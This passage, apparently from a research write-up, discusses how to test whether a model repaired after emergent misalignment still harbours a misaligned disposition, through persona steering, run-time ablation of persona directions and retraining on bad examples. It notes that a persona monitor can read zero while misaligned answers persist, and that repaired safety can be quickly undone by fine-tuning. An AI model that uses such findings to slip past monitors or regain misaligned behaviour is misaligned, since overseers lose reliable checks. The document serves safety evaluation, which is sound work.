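Applying the test to a corrected model also requires different scoring. Nadaf measured each model's rise from its own starting point, which can hide a disposition that has raised the starting point itself. Suppose $m$ starts at −10 in the original model and −7 in the corrected one, and rises by 40 per unit of dose in both. At a dose of 0.1, both have risen by 4, so they appear equally susceptible. But the misaligned answers become as likely as the aligned ones at a dose of 0.25 in the original model and only 0.175 in the corrected one. A tester should therefore also report the starting values and the dose at which each model reaches the same fixed level. Nadaf tried parity between the two answers as that level, but no model reached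 it at a usable dose, so a lower level may be necessary.

### The original model as the baseline

Steering can make a perfectly healthy model misbehave. In a separate experiment, Nadaf steered the unedited Qwen model towards the persona and let it write answers:

| Dose | Misaligned answers, persona direction | Misaligned answers, random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 0% |
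| 0.20 | 5.6% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 0% |

At the highest of these doses, the never-misaligned model behaved worse than copies that Nadaf had misaligned by fine-tuning, which gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Stronger steering made most answers incoherent, and at a dose of 0.50 only 4.7% were coherent.

If a corrected model turns villainous under steering, this is evidence of a remaining disposition only if the model misbehaves more than the original at the same steering strength, or needs weaker steering to misbehave at the same rate. Without that difference, the result is not unusual, because any model that can portray a villain may also turn villainous when steered.

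Low doses are the most useful for this comparison because the original model almost never misbehaves at them. At a dose of 0.15, it would give about two misaligned answers in 700, while a corrected model with a 3% rate would give about 21. At 0.30, the same difference of about 3 percentage points would be hard to distinguish from noise. Answers to the same question also tend to be similar, so Nadaf treats each question as one observation, which leaves far fewer than 700 observations.

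The tester should repeat the comparison with prompts that include cues from the harmful training. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment under such cues in models that showed almost none without them, so a corrected model might be easier to push into misalignment only when the cues are present.

A corrected model may be easier to push into harmful behavior without having kept a harmful disposition, because harmless fine-tuning can also destabilize a model's personas. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had four models play 100 different characters and answer a moral questionnaire ten times as each. They measured stability as the inverse of the average spread between repeated answers. Fine-tuning on insecure code reduced stability by 75% on average, but fine-tuning on secure code also reduced it by 60%, so most of the loss occurred even without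 harmful data. Insecure code did have a distinct effect, making answers move by two or more points on the six-point scale more often.

Their experiment measured role-play, not resistance to steering, but it is a good reason to add a second baseline. This baseline, a benign twin, would start from the original model and go through the same two rounds of fine-tuning as the corrected model, with harmless data in place of the harmful data. Suppose the corrected model reaches a 5% misalignment rate at a dose of 0.12 and the original at 0.20. If the twin reaches that rate at 0.13, most of the difference between the two models comes from fine-tuning itself. If the twin reaches it at 0.19, the harmful data is the more likely cause.

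As with a refitted probe, the misaligned model shows whether the test is sensitive enough: it should be easier to tip than the original.

### Removing the persona while the model runs

The opposite intervention removes the persona directions from a misaligned model's activations as it answers. If the misbehaviour depends entirely on those directions, it should stop. Nadaf tested this at three layers of a Qwen model that other researchers had misaligned. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, a relative reduction of 36% (95% interval: 17% to 52%). When random directions were removed instead, the rate was 28.2%.

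Removing the persona directions reduced the misbehaviour, but most of it remained. A low reading therefore does not show that the disposition is gone. After the removal, a monitor on those directions at those layers would read zero, yet more than one answer in six was still misaligned.

Removing the persona directions had a much stronger effect when Nadaf did it throughout the harmful fine-tuning than at run time. The resulting models gave no misaligned answers, compared with 27.5% when random directions were removed instead. One explanation is that a disposition needs the persona directions to form but can later act through other routes. Another is that removal at run time is a weaker intervention, for example because the layers in between can write the persona back. Nadaf's data do not distinguish between these explanations.

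The training-time result is also harder to interpret because the models did not learn the narrow bad behaviour in the training data either. The intervention may have prevented them from representing a bad character of any kind. Nadaf did not run the test that would have distinguished this from a specific effect on misalignment.

Both explanations of the partial effect are reasons not to rely on one direction or one small set. Adding the persona directions can cause misalignment, but this does not mean that they account for all of it. To test a corrected model, a tester can remove the monitored directions at run time on prompts that still produce some misaligned answers. If the misaligned answers persist, something other than those directions can also produce them. When such answers are rare, as in the GPT-4o model with a rate of 0.41%, scoring prepared answers with $m$ would need far fewer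 samples than waiting for the model to write them.

### Retraining on bad examples

Unlike steering, retraining doesn't require the tester to know which direction to push. The tester fine-tunes the corrected and original models on the same bad examples, in the same order and with the same settings, and counts how many examples each needs before its misalignment rate reaches, say, 5%. If the original model needs 400 and the corrected model needs 150, some trace of the earlier harmful training probably remains. But if the benign twin needs 160, ordinary fine-tuning explains most of the difference.

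No study of emergent misalignment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how many bad examples a repaired model and its original version each need to become misaligned. The closest results come from related settings, and they do not all agree.

After the same harmless fine-tuning, a repaired model can comply with more harmful requests than the original model. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues took Llama 3 8B models that they had made safer with probes and fine-tuned them on 400 harmless conversations. The StrongREJECT score for harmful compliance rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in one version and from 0.08 to 0.91 in another. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct scored only 0.12 after the same fine-tuning.

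Because the conversations were harmless, the repaired models can hardly have learned to comply with harmful requests from them. Their safety must have been much easier to undo than the original model's. However, Libon and colleagues repaired the models by training against probes, and repairs made by ordinary corrective fine-tuning could be more durable. Complying with harmful requests is also a different behaviour from answering innocent questions in a villain's voice.

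Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, come closest to a relearning test for emergent misalignment. They trained small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on bad advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. To make the starting points equal, they began the last round from checkpoints where the misalignment rate was back within 3 percentage points of its original level. Misalignment returned faster when the first round of bad advice had lasted longer, and this held across the model families they tested.

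They explain this with a formula for how one training step changes the probability of an aligned answer. In its simplest form, for an answer of a single token, the new data pull the probability by an amount proportional to

$$\pi^+\pi^-\,\langle \tilde{\pi}^+ - \tilde{\pi}^-,\; p\rangle.$$

Here $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the model's overall probabilities of giving an aligned and a misaligned answer. $\tilde{\pi}^+$ and $\tilde{\pi}^-$ describe how likely it is to give each particular answer within those two kinds, and $p$ is the distribution of answers in the training data. A behavioural test measures only $\pi^-$, so it can't distinguish two models that both misbehave 1% of the time but would give different misaligned answers.

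Suppose the bad training data always contain the misaligned answer A, which makes up 10% of the original model's rare misaligned answers and 60% of the corrected model's. The inner product is −0.1 for the original model and −0.6 for the corrected one, so the first step of retraining pushes the corrected model towards misalignment six times as strongly.

Huang and colleagues also looked for this trace directly, by measuring the probability that the repaired models assigned to the original bad advice. In Gemma 2 2B, after 1,024 steps of bad advice and a repair that returned behaviour to its starting level, the average log-probability per token was still about 0.18 higher than before any of this training, which makes a typical token about 20% more probable. The log-probability was above its starting value in all three runs, although the upward trend with longer bad training was noisy.

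Some of this increase may be unrelated to misalignment. The repaired model was trained on advice in two rounds, so it may have assigned a higher probability to any advice in that style. Comparing it with a model trained only on the good advice would show how much of the increase this explains. The relearning result has a similar weakness, since the models with a longer first round also had more training overall. The evidence is therefore stronger for a lasting trace of the first round than for a lasting disposition.

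Repeated rounds of harmful training can also become less effective. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer unsafe questions in five rounds, each followed by safety training. The share of unsafe answers at the end of each harmful round tended to fall from one round to the next. If each round simply primed the model for the next, one would expect that share to rise. But the share remaining after each round of safety training tended to rise, so the safety training also became less effective.

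These results are compatible with a faster relapse, because Zhang and colleagues compared the model's behavior at the end of each round, not the speed of relapse. A model could relapse sooner but settle at a lower rate. Their model's general abilities also declined modestly over the five rounds, so cumulative degradation may explain part of both trends.

### An apparent immunity caused by longer answers

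Differences between the good and bad training data can also distort a relearning test. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, then on the risky advice again. They tested it throughout on eight harmless questions, with 50 answers to each. Misalignment rose sharply in the first round, and 40 safe examples reversed most of the rise. The model stayed aligned when the risky advice returned, so the safe training seemed to have made it immune.

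However, the safe answers, which GPT-4o had written, were also much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues replaced them with safe answers about as long as the risky ones, the realigned model lost its immunity and became misaligned again. They saw similar trends with bad medical advice.

They do not establish why length mattered. One possibility is that longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so the same number of examples amounts to more training. In an experiment on mixing several kinds of bad advice, Nadaf avoided this problem by giving each model the same number of answer tokens instead of the same number of examples. Another possibility is that the model came to associate long answers with good advice and short ones with bad. In that case, matching the total number of tokens would not be enough, and the answers would need to be similar in length.

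The experiment with matched lengths shows that a repaired model can become misaligned again, but not that it does so faster than the original model did the first time. The paper is also inconsistent about the speed of repair. According to its abstract, the rapid realignment largely disappeared once the lengths matched, but the results still describe realignment soon after the change. The best-supported finding is that the format of the corrective data can make a model resist renewed misalignment, so this resistance may not mean the repair was thorough.

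### Settings and examples for a relearning test

The training settings can also determine the result. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) studies unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget specific data, and tests how easily further training brings the data back. Its baseline is a "gold" model that never trained on the data. The original model has the same role in a test of repair. With one common optimizer, SGD, no model recovered anything. With another, Adafactor, all of them lost their general abilities. Very low and very high learning rates caused the same two failures. A tester who used such settings would find no difference between the corrected and original models, even if the disposition remained in the corrected one.

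The number of bad examples matters just as much. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), one model trained to stop deceiving stayed at a deception rate of 2% to 3% after ten bad examples but reached 88% after 25. A test that stopped at ten would have made the repair look robust, while one that began at 100 would probably have found both the corrected and the original model misaligned, without showing which had lapsed first. The tester therefore needs to measure at many closely spaced numbers of examples and repeat the run with several random seeds.

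A corrected model may also relapse when retrained on the examples that first misaligned it simply because it remembers them. *Distance Is Not Enough* found that retraining on the forgotten examples recovered far more than retraining on substitutes. If insecure code misaligned the model, a better test is to retrain it on bad medical advice it was never trained on. A faster relapse on the new data would be harder to attribute to memory of particular answers and would fit better with a persona that is still easy to reach.

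Even then, a corrected model could relapse twice as fast as the original when retrained, yet behave identically to it in every condition before that. By the definition of removal used here, its disposition would be gone, although a developer who plans further fine-tuning would have good reason to care about the faster relapse. A fast relapse is best treated as a reason to search harder for prompts on which the corrected model already misbehaves.
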